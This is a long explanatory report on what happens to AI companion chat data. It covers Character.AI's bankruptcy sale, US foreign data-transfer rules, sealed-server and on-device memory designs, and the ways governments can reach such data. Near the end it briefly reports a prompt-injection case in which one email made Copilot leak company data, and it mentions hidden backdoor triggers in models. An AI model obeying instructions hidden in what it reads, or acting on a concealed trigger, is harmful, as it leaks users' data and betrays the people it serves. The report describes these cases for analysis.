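Character.AI denies that it is selling user data to a data buyer. Its *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) explains that Smirks and Pangs will keep the service running, and that accounts and chat histories must move with it so that people can carry on. This benefits anyone attached to a character, since Disney's bid alone would not have kept the app open. A business that wants to keep its users also has more reason to protect their secrets than one that bought a database to resell. But an official who obtained the chats could learn the same things from them in either case.

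The company has also promised not to transfer the accounts of under-18s or the data associated with them. This only partly meets one of the states' main objections. The promise can cover only the children whom Character.AI has identified as children, and some children will have entered a false birth date. It also appears to be based on the user's current age, but the states argued that the law protects chats that people wrote as minors. A 19-year-old's account may contain three years of those chats. The company did not promise in the announcement to delete the children's data that it keeps, and it might have to preserve some of that data as evidence for the lawsuits.

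### The terms the states oppose

The opening contract, signed on 16 November, required a court order letting the chats move "without requiring any further consent of any third parties". It also required the court to find that the buyer was not liable for users' earlier interactions with the service. Character.AI's promises in the contract about user consent and age checks expire when the sale closes, and the buyer made no commitments about privacy or safety after that, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*. Character.AI has since added an exclusion for under-18s.

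On 23 November, the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia challenged the sale. They objected that the buyer could ignore Character.AI's privacy policy and users' deletion requests, and could pass the data to a related company or a new owner without telling anyone. They asked the judge to reject Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder, but he did not. He has not yet ruled on their request to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data from any sale.

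Character.AI's privacy policy told users "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", but it also warned that personal data might pass to a new company if Character.AI was sold, according to ConductAtlas' *Business Transfer Disclosure*. Under American bankruptcy law, if a company's policy forbids it to pass personal data to outsiders, a court can approve a sale that breaks the policy only after an independent privacy ombudsman has been appointed and only if nobody has shown that the sale would violate other laws. This safeguard does not apply if the policy allows the transfer, so Character.AI has a fairly strong argument based on its own policy. The states' better arguments rest on other laws, such as the federal rule that companies need a parent's permission to share data about children under 13.

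The judge could also approve the sale with conditions. When the American electronics chain RadioShack went bankrupt in 2015 and tried to sell its customer records, states objected, and the buyer agreed to take only some of the data and let customers opt out. A similar order for Character.AI could let each adult choose whether their chat history is transferred or deleted.

### Who is behind the buyer

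Octave Fund I, which Octave Advisors manages, owns all of Smirks and Pangs. The fund's investors are not public, which is normal for a private investment fund and is not evidence that any of them are foreign. Limited partners in such funds contribute money but usually have no say in decisions. American fund managers generally have to tell the securities regulator roughly what share of each fund belongs to non-Americans, but not who those investors are.

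The attorneys general noted that the sale contract allows foreign investors whose names the buyer would share only with Character.AI. The clause doesn't show that there are any, and users and the states could not check. CFIUS, the committee that made Kunlun sell Grindr, can ask for the identities of a fund's foreign limited partners, as the law firm Covington (2023) notes, but only in a deal it is reviewing.

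### How 23andMe kept some foreign bidders out

The American DNA-testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, holding the genetic data of about 15 million people. The next month it said it would reject bids from entities that were based in "countries of concern", such as China and Russia, or had controlling investments from them. 23andMe (2025) cited customers' privacy, national security and the delay from a regulatory review that such a bid would probably fail. The company also required all bidders to guarantee that they would follow its privacy policies, and asked for a neutral representative to examine how any deal would affect customers' data.

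Character.AI does not appear to have set a similar limit. The court-approved sale notice lists deadlines and procedures for bidders but no bar on bidders from particular countries. The standard contract published the next day contained no rules for handling users' data.

In 23andMe's case, the Justice Department also told the court that the law already put restrictions on selling genomic data to firms at least half-owned by companies based in those countries, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says 23andMe Deal Could Prompt National Security Review* (2025). The court later approved a sale to a nonprofit led by 23andMe's founder. A bidding rule would still have been useful for Character.AI, because the law is much clearer about DNA than about conversations.

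### The Data Security Program

The restriction the Justice Department cited comes from its Data Security Program, which took effect on 8 April 2025. The department's overview, *Data Security*, describes the rules as "effectively export controls" on Americans' personal data. The department's regulation, *Access To U.S. Sensitive Personal Data And Government-Related Data* (2025), covers six countries of concern: China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela.

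It restricts dealings with those governments and with "covered persons". A foreign company is a covered person if it is based in a country of concern, or if covered owners together hold at least 50 per cent of it, directly or through other companies. For example, if a Chinese resident owns half of company A, A owns all of companies B and C, and B and C hold 20 and 30 per cent of company D, then D is a covered person too. Foreigners who live mainly in a country of concern or work for a covered company are also covered persons. The attorney general can add anyone else who acts for such a country or is under its control.

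A company organised solely under American law counts as American even if a Chinese parent owns all of it, unless the attorney general designates it. A Chinese citizen living in California also counts as American.

The program applies to six kinds of personal data once an American company deals in enough of it within 12 months.

| Type of data | Applies above | What a companion might hold |
|---|---|---|
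| Genetic and similar biological data | 100 people for genomes, 1,000 for the rest | Almost never any |
| Biometric identifiers | 1,000 people | Voiceprints or face scans used to recognise users |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices | A phone's position to within 1,000 metres |
| Health data | 10,000 people | Remarks or inferences about illness, mood, sex or medicines |
| Financial data | 10,000 people | Card and payment records |
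| Linked personal identifiers | 100,000 people | An email address together with an IP address |

Removing names or encrypting the data does not take it outside the program. CFIUS, by contrast, disregards encrypted data that the company cannot decrypt.

The program prohibits data brokerage with a covered person, which means selling data, licensing access to it or making a similar commercial deal. It allows some employment, supplier and investment agreements if the American company follows federal security requirements designed to keep covered persons from reading the data. Small passive investments are exempt. A limited partner in a fund qualifies for this exemption only if it contributes nothing but capital, holds less than 10 per cent of the American company and has no influence over decisions.

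The rules on suppliers close a gap in the 2024 law that forced TikTok's sale. An American companion company that sends its users' chats to a model MiniMax runs in China has a supplier agreement with a covered person. The model needs readable text, so the company would struggle to meet the security requirements.

But a transfer counts as data brokerage only if the recipient did not collect the data directly from the people concerned. When an American chats with Talkie, MiniMax's service collects the chat directly from the user, so the ban on brokerage does not apply.

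### Whether a chat counts as sensitive data

Chats can qualify because of what they contain, although private conversation is not one of the six categories. The program's definition of health data includes anything that "indicates, reveals, or describes" a person's physical or mental health. Its examples include psychological history, sexual health and the use of prescribed medicines. The entry about the woman who stopped taking her tablets qualifies, and so would an inference that she was depressed.

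Character.AI has about 19 million American accounts, excluding those of minors. It would reach the health threshold if one in 1,900 of these accounts belonged to someone who had mentioned a health problem, assuming each belonged to a different person. If a third of users had health information in memory, a companion would reach that threshold with 30,000 American users and CFIUS's threshold with about three million.

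Two exceptions might remove the chats from the program's coverage. The program is based on the same emergency law as the Commerce Department's powers over foreign software, so the regulation excludes personal communications and informational materials from its definition of sensitive personal data.

It defines a personal communication as a message, sent by post, phone or similar means, that does not transfer "anything of value". A company selling transcripts could argue that each one is a private message that nobody paid for. The wording supports this argument, because it excludes personal communications as a kind of data, whatever anyone later does with them. The government could reply that Congress wanted to protect people who write letters and make calls, and that a company selling millions of other people's messages is transferring something of great value. If every private message were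 exempt, a clinic could sell its patients' emails to a Chinese firm, which would defeat the purpose of covering health data. The government has the better argument, though no court appears to have decided the point.

The exception for informational materials covers only expressive work, such as publications, films and artworks, that was complete when the parties made the deal. Many Character.AI chats are romances or adventures that users wrote with a character, and a lawyer could fairly call some of them fiction. But the exception would not protect conversations that users had not yet written.

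The derived profile is less likely to qualify for either exception. An entry such as "Stopped medication after separating from Mark" is neither a message that anyone sent nor a creative work. The regulation gives a similar example, in which a company links several databases to the same individuals and sells the result. The exception does not apply there because the company has substantively altered the material. A buyer that received only the profiles would have the part of the memory that is most useful to an intelligence agency and most clearly covered by the program.

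The program can also cover licensing a model trained on chats. In another of the regulation's examples, an American subsidiary licenses a chatbot to its parent in a country of concern, knowing that the chatbot can reproduce health data from its training material. The program prohibits the licence because the parent could extract that data by prompting the chatbot.

### The 2024 data broker act

Congress passed the Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act in April 2024, in the same package as the TikTok law. It bars data brokers from selling or otherwise providing Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to a company that one of them controls. A company counts as controlled if owners based in one of those countries hold at least 20 per cent of it, as in the TikTok law. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the act.

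The act covers much more of what people tell a companion than the program does. The Justice Department's *Data Security Program* (2025) lists private communications, information about sexual behaviour and information about minors among the data that the act generally covers but the program does not. The act has no minimum number of people, so one user's chats are enough for it to apply.

The law's weakness is its definition of a data broker, a company that provides, for payment or something else of value, data about Americans that it "did not collect directly from such individuals". Character.AI collected the chats from the people who typed them, so it is not a broker when it sells them. The profile is less clear because the company's software inferred parts of it. A regulator might argue that the company did not collect those parts directly, but the argument would probably fail because the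 inferences come from words that users gave the company.

After the sale, however, Smirks and Pangs could be a broker under the act if it resold the old chats, because it did not collect them from users. It would have collected any new chats itself.

### One sale under both sets of rules

Suppose an American companion company with 400,000 American users goes bankrupt and sells its app and stored conversational memory to a company in Singapore. A games firm in Shanghai owns 30 per cent of the buyer, and a Singaporean family owns the rest. The woman with the tablets, who lives in Ohio, is one of the users.

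The Data Security Program applies to this sale because the seller is American and selling a business that includes data counts as selling the data. The data is also well over the threshold, since a third of 400,000 users would be about 133,000 people with health information. But the buyer is not a covered person, because it is based in Singapore and Chinese owners hold less than half of it. The seller therefore only has to make the buyer promise not to resell the data to a country of concern or a covered person, and report any breach of that promise it learns of. A bankrupt company that is about to close will not be monitoring the buyer for breaches.

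The buyer could also hire engineers in Shanghai to maintain the memory without selling anything. The program generally does not restrict employment agreements between foreign companies and foreign workers, unless the parties arranged them to evade the rules.

Under the 2024 act, the Shanghai firm's 30 per cent stake makes the buyer Chinese-controlled, and the chats count as private communications. But the seller is not a data broker, because it collected the chats itself, so both sets of rules allow the sale. CFIUS could still review it as a foreign takeover, though the parties might not have to file.

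A different buyer changes the result under the program more often than under the act.

| Who obtains the chats | Data Security Program | 2024 act |
|---|---|---|
| A company based in Shanghai | Prohibits the sale if no exception applies | Does not apply, because the seller collected the chats |
| A Singapore company with 30 per cent Chinese ownership | Allows the sale but requires a promise not to resell to covered persons | Does not apply, for the same reason |
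| A Singapore company with 50 per cent Chinese ownership | Prohibits the sale if no exception applies | Does not apply, for the same reason |
| A Delaware company that a Shanghai parent owns | Allows the sale but restricts the parent's investment and access | Does not apply, for the same reason |
| A Shanghai company that buys the old chats from the first American buyer | Prohibits the resale if no exception applies | Probably prohibits the resale, because the first buyer did not collect them |

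Congress could close much of the gap by extending the act to companies that sell data they collected themselves, at least for private communications and health data. The Justice Department could lower its 50 per cent ownership test to 20 per cent, but the test would then cover many ordinary companies with Chinese shareholders. The attorney general can already take the narrower step of designating a particular buyer as a covered person, but officials would have to notice the sale in time. They would probably notice a bankruptcy as prominent as Character.AI's, but not the private sale of a small app.

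Both sets of rules protect only Americans' data. If Character.AI's figures for users and accounts are comparable, about seven in eight of its users live outside the United States. An American company could sell the chats of users in Manila or São Paulo to a buyer in Shanghai without breaking either set of rules. Europeans could rely on the GDPR, but a regulator would have to enforce it against a bankrupt company or a buyer with no office in Europe.

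### Who could obtain the chats after the sale

If the court approves the sale, American officials will be able to order Smirks and Pangs to hand over chats, much as they can order Character.AI now. The chats of users in Italy or Brazil would therefore stay within reach of the same foreign state. The two sets of rules restrict which other states could buy the chats or gain authority over a company that holds them, but they do not limit what American officials can demand.

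The new owner could comply with an order to hand over chats because its software must be able to read them to continue the conversations. Leaving old transcripts out of a sale protects users better than a buyer's promise to handle them carefully, since the buyer can't hand over transcripts it never received. But a companion without its memory is worth less to its users and to the creditors.

Bankruptcy makes a sale unusually public, whereas a CFIUS review is confidential. Anyone could read the contract, the price and the objections, and the judge made Character.AI name the backer. This openness ends when the sale closes. Under the opening contract, Smirks and Pangs could then resell the data without telling users or the court.

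The attorney general can amend or revoke the Data Security Program at any time and can license a deal that the program would otherwise prohibit. Only Congress can repeal the 2024 act. Shannon could make limits on use and resale enforceable in court by writing them into the order approving the sale. They would bind a later owner only if the order required them to transfer with the data.

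## Memory kept on the device or in sealed servers

Character.AI can sell its users' chats because it keeps them on servers in a form it can read. A company would have far less to sell or hand over if each user's memory stayed on the user's phone, encrypted with keys the company doesn't hold. This is difficult because the language model needs readable text and is often too large to run on a phone. To address this problem, Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024, a system of sealed servers that runs models for Siri and other features. An AI companion could use the same design.

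### One message through Apple's system

Suppose the woman who stopped taking her tablets has a companion built this way. Her iPhone stores the entries about the tablets and Mark, and encrypts them with keys that depend on her passcode and a secret in the phone's chip. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a technical description of the design, Apple can't guess or disable the passcode.

If a companion's memory is kept on the phone, then when a user writes that she can't sleep again, the phone searches that memory and picks the few entries relevant to her message. If the small model on the phone can answer her, nothing leaves the device. Apple's new assistant, Siri AI, finds personal information in a similar way, using a search index that Apple (2026) says works entirely on the device.

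If the question is too hard, the phone puts her message and the chosen entries into a request for a larger model. The phone gets a list of available servers, checks what software each is running, and encrypts the request so that only servers that pass the check can open it. The request goes through a relay run by another company, which hides her internet address from Apple. It also carries a single-use credential proving that she may use the service without revealing who she is.

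The server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the reply, and then deletes the request and the reply. Engineers can't log in to it remotely, and it has no general-purpose log that might capture her text by accident. Each restart destroys the keys to anything left on its disk. Her companion can mention Mark the next day only because the phone sends the entry again.

### How the phone checks a server

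Remote attestation lets the phone check which software a server is running before sending it anything. As the server starts, a security chip computes a fingerprint of the software, a string of characters that changes completely if a single byte is altered. The chip signs the fingerprint with a private key that never leaves it, and Apple certifies that key after inspecting the server. The phone verifies the signature and the certificate, then sends the server data only if the fingerprint appears in a public log.

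Apple can't remove an entry from the log without outsiders noticing. It also publishes the software so that researchers can look for anything that copies users' data. But it can publish up to 90 days after the log entry, and it releases only part of the source code. Researchers have to analyse the rest as machine code, where a hidden change is harder to spot.

The design also makes it hard to attack one chosen person. The equipment that distributes requests doesn't know whose they are, so it can't steer the woman's messages to a server that someone has tampered with. If Apple had 10,000 servers, an attacker controlled one of them, and the woman sent 50 requests a day, that server would process about two of her requests a year. The attacker could still recognise her from those two if they mentioned Mark and her employer.

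In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, where the servers use Intel processors, NVIDIA graphics chips and a Google security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* states that Apple devices still trust only software that Apple has approved. iDrop News' *Siri Isn’t Gemini* reports that only the most demanding tasks go to Google. When Apple announced the change, outsiders could not yet inspect the Google-hosted part and largely had to take Apple's word for its security, according to Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy*. Apple promised to publish the software for that part too and to give researchers access to live servers.

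### What Siri keeps

Siri AI reached iPhones in September 2026 as a beta. It has its own app, where people can return to old conversations, so some will probably use it as a companion. Klosowski (2026), in *How to Limit What Apple's New Siri AI Can Access*, warns that it has much deeper access to the phone's contents than the old Siri. Siri AI can keep conversations for 30 days, a year or forever, and by default it syncs them across the user's devices through iCloud, according to Engadget's *How to use the new Siri app in iOS 27*.

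Apple promised at launch to sync Siri conversation history "privately", which doesn't settle whether Apple holds a key to it. If it does, the sealed servers protect a conversation while Siri answers, but Apple can still read the stored copy.

Levytam (2026), in *Apple Developing Siri AI 'Memory Graph' for Personal Context*, describes unfinished code for a memory of the user's relationships, routines and health. This memory would be a derived profile much like those of ChatGPT and Replika. Where Apple stores the profile and who holds the keys will matter more than how it runs the model.

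A promise not to store requests also limits how Apple can improve its models. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a security firm's review, notes that the promise can hold for servers that only answer requests, but not for servers that train models on them. Under Apple's older arrangements for Siri, described in its February 2026 notice *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, the company could keep transcripts for up to two years, filed under a random identifier that changed several times an hour. AppleInsider's *Apple has altered course on using customer data to train its AI* (2026) reports that since September Apple has asked users for permission to train on their data. Users who agree give Apple text that the sealed servers would have deleted.

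### What a phone can do alone

A phone can easily store a companion's memory of its conversations, since a heavy user's transcripts for a year take up less space than a few photos. Running the model is harder. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up 4 gigabytes, and the phone has to read all of it from memory for each word fragment it writes. A recent high-end phone reads about 75 gigabytes a second, so it could produce at most about 19 fragments, or 14 words, a second, which is three times as fast as most people read.

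Apple's largest server model reportedly derives from a version of Google's Gemini with about 1.2 trillion parameters, which would fill 600 gigabytes at the same precision. Small models store fewer facts and make more mistakes in long chains of reasoning. They can keep up a warm, coherent conversation about material the software gives them, which is most of what a companion does, but they are a worse choice when the woman asks whether it is safe to stop her tablets suddenly.

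Small models also take in less text at once. In 2025 the on-device model that Apple offered to app developers could handle about 3,000 words, including its reply. The 3,300-word profile in the earlier example would not have fitted, so a local companion has to be good at choosing which entries to give the model.

Many people don't own a suitable phone. Siri AI needs at least an iPhone 15 Pro, and Apple's best on-device model runs only on the iPhone Air, 17 Pro and 17 Pro Max. Apple did not offer Siri AI in China. It also did not offer it on iPhones in the European Union at launch, and it blames EU competition law for this. Even a German or Chinese user with a suitable iPhone may therefore not be able to get this protection.

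Home computers do better. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI found that the best models that could run on a single consumer graphics card were about nine months behind the leading models.

### Google, WhatsApp, Confer and Lumo

Google announced a similar system, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It runs on Google's own chips and at first supported Pixel phone features such as recording summaries. The British firm NCC Group reviewed it and found a timing weakness in the relay that hides users' IP addresses. Google considered the risk low. The ordinary Gemini app is separate, and Google can read the chats it keeps there.

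WhatsApp's version, Private Processing, summarises unread messages and suggests wording on servers that WhatsApp's owner, Meta, runs with AMD and NVIDIA hardware. The phone checks these servers against a log that another company keeps. Unlike Private Processing, the Meta AI chatbot in the same app remembers facts about its users, and in most countries Meta uses their conversations with it to choose advertisements. WhatsApp's encryption does not keep Meta from reading what users tell the chatbot, though a user could easily assume that it does.

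Confer, from Moxie Marlinspike, the creator of the encrypted messaging app Signal, runs its model on a sealed server and encrypts saved chats. The encryption keys come from a passkey, a login secret held on the user's devices, so Confer can't read the chat history it stores.

Lumo, from the Swiss company Proton, also encrypts saved chats with keys that only the user can unlock. But its model runs on ordinary servers, which have to decrypt each message to answer it. Users have to trust Proton's promise to keep no logs.

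| Service | Where the large model runs | What remains between conversations | Who can read what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siri AI | Sealed servers at Apple and Google | History on the user's devices and in iCloud | The user, and Apple if it holds an iCloud key |
| Google's Private AI Compute | Google's sealed servers | Nothing on those servers | Nobody |
| WhatsApp's Private Processing | Meta's sealed servers | Nothing on those servers | Nobody |
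| Meta AI | Meta's ordinary servers | Chats and remembered facts | The user and Meta |
| Confer | Sealed servers | Encrypted history on the company's servers | The user |
| Lumo | Proton's ordinary servers | Encrypted history on Proton's servers | The user |

A companion has to remember past conversations, and Google's and WhatsApp's systems don't, so they would need a memory on the phone. Confer's design is closest to what a companion needs, because the user's history carries over to a new device without the company being able to read it.

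### Breaking the sealed hardware

Researchers have broken the security of several chips that sealed servers rely on. In autumn 2025, teams in Europe and the United States published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Each used a small device placed between a server's processor and its memory to observe or interfere with the encrypted traffic. The parts cost about $50 for Battering RAM and less than $1,000 for each of the other two. The attacker needed physical access to the server and control of its operating system, which a cloud company's staff can get but a stranger on the internet normally can't.

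Battering RAM let researchers read and alter data that Intel and AMD processors were supposed to protect. WireTap and TEE.fail exposed the private keys that Intel's hardware uses to sign attestations. Someone with such a key can make an ordinary computer pass for a sealed one, and a phone that relied on that signature alone would send that computer readable text. TEE.fail also showed that an exposed key could undermine the protection of NVIDIA's graphics chips.

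Intel and AMD replied that their products were not designed to withstand physical attacks of this kind, and advised customers to protect the machines. That answer is reasonable for a bank worried about hackers but inadequate for a companion's users, because a state can search a data centre on its own territory with a warrant and order the operator's staff to help.

Apple's design accounts for physical attacks. Apple photographs the components of its own servers before sealing them, and a third party observes the checks on arrival. For the Google-hosted servers, it keeps a tamper-evident list of every machine. For components that could leak user data, it also requires attestation from at least two independent manufacturers, so one stolen signing key should not be enough to defeat the check. None of the three attacks targeted Apple's own chips, and all of them came before Apple expanded to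 Google's servers.

### The British order to Apple

In early 2025 the British government secretly gave Apple a technical capability notice under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. The Washington Post revealed the notice on 7 February. Such a notice requires a company to maintain the ability to help with investigations, but officials still need a separate warrant to get a particular person's data.

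The reported target was Advanced Data Protection, an optional iCloud setting. By default, Apple holds the keys to the data iCloud encrypts, so it can open a phone's backup if a court orders it to. With the setting on, only the user's devices hold the keys to backups, photos, notes and most other data. Later that February, Apple began withdrawing the setting from British users.

According to Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers*, the first notice reportedly covered users worldwide. American officials objected, and President Trump compared it to "something that you hear about with China". In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that Britain had withdrawn the notice and issued another for "British users" only. Privacy International, which is challenging the powers in court, notes that outsiders don't know whether the term means residents, citizens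 or anyone in the country.

Apple had challenged the first notice before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about British surveillance. The tribunal dismissed the case in October 2025 because circumstances had changed. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor* reports that the tribunal also refused to make the government disclose the terms of any new notice. Apple filed a second challenge in 2026.

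The government would not confirm that a notice existed, and in February 2026 Britain's information commissioner decided that the Home Office was entitled to refuse (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026). On 19 November the tribunal's three judges took a different view and stated that the government "has given Apple a technical capability notice". They inferred that officials had authorised newspaper briefings about it, so confirming it would tell Britain's enemies little they didn't already know. They said "anyone with even a passing interest" knew, as quoted in Stanciuc's *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (2026).

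The notice's contents remain secret. In the first half of 2027, the tribunal will consider whether the notice is lawful. New British users can't turn on Advanced Data Protection. Those who already have it will eventually have to turn it off to keep using iCloud, but Apple had not set a deadline by 19 November, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

The government compares its powers to a judge's authority to let police search a criminal's home. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said that such decisions belong to elected governments and judges, not "the boardrooms of technology companies". That is a reasonable defence of warrants, but a warrant applies to one suspect's home, whereas the notice led Apple to withdraw a security feature from everyone in Britain. Apple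 also questions whether the Act gives ministers any power over the security features a company sells.

The notice made it easier for a foreign state to read Britons' data. Apple is an American company, and American officials with a warrant can now obtain a Londoner's backup that Apple previously could not have opened. If the woman with the tablets lives in London and her companion keeps its memory on her iPhone, her backup may include a copy. The app's developer can exclude the memory from backups, and she can make an encrypted backup on her own computer instead. Apple still encrypts some data for all users, including saved passwords and health records, with keys it doesn't hold, and a companion's memory could be encrypted the same way.

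### Other ways to reach a protected memory

The most direct way for a government to get memory kept on a phone is to order a software update. The companion's software can read the memory whenever the user opens it, so whoever controls the next version can make it copy the memory. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order for Apple to write software that would make it easier to guess the passcode of a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after someone else opened the phone.

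The public checks on Apple's servers are better than those on its phones. A server runs only software that is in the public log, and an attacker can't choose whose request it handles. But Apple's update system approves each iOS installation for the individual phone, so it could in principle approve a special version for one person. The companion's developer can also issue updates, and a small company is less likely than Apple to spend years fighting a government order in court.

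Metadata, which is information about a communication other than its content, also remains. Apple says in its September 2026 privacy notice that it may record the approximate size of requests to its sealed servers, the feature in use and how long the answer took, without linking them to an account. Users can export a report of what their devices sent. Apple can see more metadata in iCloud, including when a user last changed a file, even with Advanced Data Protection on. The times when a companion's memory grows could reveal that someone talks to it at 3 a.m. every night.

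A state can also order a company to start collecting metadata. In 2021 Swiss authorities, acting on a French request, made Proton record the IP address of a French climate activist who used its encrypted email. Proton could identify the activist even though it couldn't read the mailbox.

Safety checks can give the company a readable copy of conversations that are otherwise sealed. A companion company may want to detect users who are planning suicide or abusing children, and might send flagged conversations to its staff. Those conversations, including many of the most sensitive, would then be open to legal orders. The software could instead run the check on the phone and show the user a helpline number without reporting anything, but a government could order the company to look for other things. In 2022, Apple dropped a plan to scan photos on iPhones for child abuse images after critics raised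 that objection.

Police can also seize the phone. Forensic companies sell tools that unlock some models, and British law lets authorities order people to hand over passwords. Refusing can bring up to two years in prison, or five in national security cases. American border officers searched about 47,000 travellers' devices in the 2024 financial year. But a state needs the person or the phone within reach, so the woman faces little risk from a foreign government until she travels.

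An attacker may not need the phone either, because an assistant that reads email can mistake instructions hidden in a message for its user's own. In 2025 researchers showed that a single email could make Microsoft's Copilot leak company data. Microsoft fixed the flaw before anyone was known to have exploited it. A companion with a user's whole conversational memory and permission to send messages would be a good target for any intelligence agency. Encryption would not prevent this kind of attack, because the companion is allowed to open the data.

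The last route is through the hardware makers. Apple's two sources of attestation for its Google-hosted servers come from independent companies, but Intel, NVIDIA and Google are all American. The US government could try to order them to certify a false server, though no such order is publicly known. A European companion provider that bought sealed servers to escape American jurisdiction would still depend on signatures from American companies.

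### A Chinese model at home

Several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and MiniMax, publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. Someone can download them and run a companion on a home computer with the internet disconnected. The weights themselves can't send anything to China. Some older file formats for weights can also contain programs, so a format that holds only numbers is safer, and the application that runs the model needs the same scrutiny as any other software. With those precautions, the woman could tell a Chinese model about her tablets without its maker learning of it.

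The maker has still decided what the model tends to say. In September 2025 CAISI, a US government body that tests AI models, reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models it tested. CAISI has an interest in finding fault with Chinese competitors, but anyone can ask a downloaded model about Tiananmen Square and see how it answers.

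Other effects are harder to notice. In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 model was more likely to write code with serious security flaws when the request mentioned topics such as Tibet. CrowdStrike ran the model itself, so the behaviour came from the weights. The company didn't think DeepSeek had necessarily intended this. A maker could also train a model to respond to a hidden trigger, as Anthropic's researchers did in their experiment.

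A downloaded model nevertheless gives its maker much less influence than a service does. The maker can't see the woman's memory, can't change the model after an election is called, and can't single her out unless it guessed in advance what she would say. She can keep the same file for years, compare its answers with another model's, or use a version that somebody has retrained. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on subjects that China censors. The maker can, however, try to influence her again through each new model she downloads.

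### What users give up

When only the user holds the keys, losing them can mean losing the data. Apple's *Advanced Data Protection Analytics & Privacy* explains that people must set up a recovery key or a trusted contact before they turn the setting on, because Apple can't restore their data for them. If the woman dropped her phone in a river and had no backup, her companion would forget Mark, the tablets and everything else. Some users have grieved for companions that were closed or altered, and her loss might feel worse because it would be her own fault.

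Users in Britain must now either let iCloud back up the memory, where Apple can read it, or keep it out of iCloud and risk losing it. A companion could reduce this problem by letting them copy the encrypted memory directly to a second device.

The company would also know less about what goes wrong. Staff couldn't search conversations for cases where the model encourages self-harm, and parents, journalists and courts would depend on copies from the user's device. The lawsuits against Character.AI concern such conversations. Researchers can test a sealed service with invented users, as Jarin and colleagues did with five ordinary services, but they would miss failures too rare to appear in their test accounts. This loss of oversight seems acceptable for adults, but the case is much harder for children, and a companion that admits them would need safeguards on the device itself.

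### Orders against a company that holds no readable memory

A foreign state can still issue orders to the companion's maker, the cloud host, the chip makers and anyone who runs the app store. Local storage doesn't reduce the number of companies it can order by much unless the user runs an open model with open-source software, in which case there may be no company to order. The British Act lets ministers require a company to remove protection "applied by or on behalf of" that company. This wording fits a service such as iCloud much better than a program the user runs alone.

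These designs have a far greater effect on what the recipients of an order could deliver. Apple can't produce a request that its servers have deleted, and Confer could hand over only an encrypted file. To get more, an order would have to make them build something new, which takes time and gives a company better grounds to object. American courts never settled whether the FBI could demand this in 2016. Chinese law is worse for users, because the Counter-Terrorism Law of 2015 requires telecoms and internet companies to give the security agencies technical help, including decryption. Users of sealed servers in Shanghai would still have to trust the company that signs the software.

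Outsiders are more likely to notice interference with these systems than with an ordinary database. A change to the server program appears in the log. British users also saw Advanced Data Protection disappear, though the government would not admit to the notice for nearly two years. A special update for one person's phone would probably stay hidden unless that person asked a specialist to examine the phone.

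Companies can withdraw these protections, as Apple did in Britain, and a government can outlaw them. A withdrawal doesn't by itself expose data that existed only on the phone, because the company never had a copy. If she hadn't already let the phone update itself overnight, the woman would find out that the terms had changed and could refuse the new backup or delete the app.
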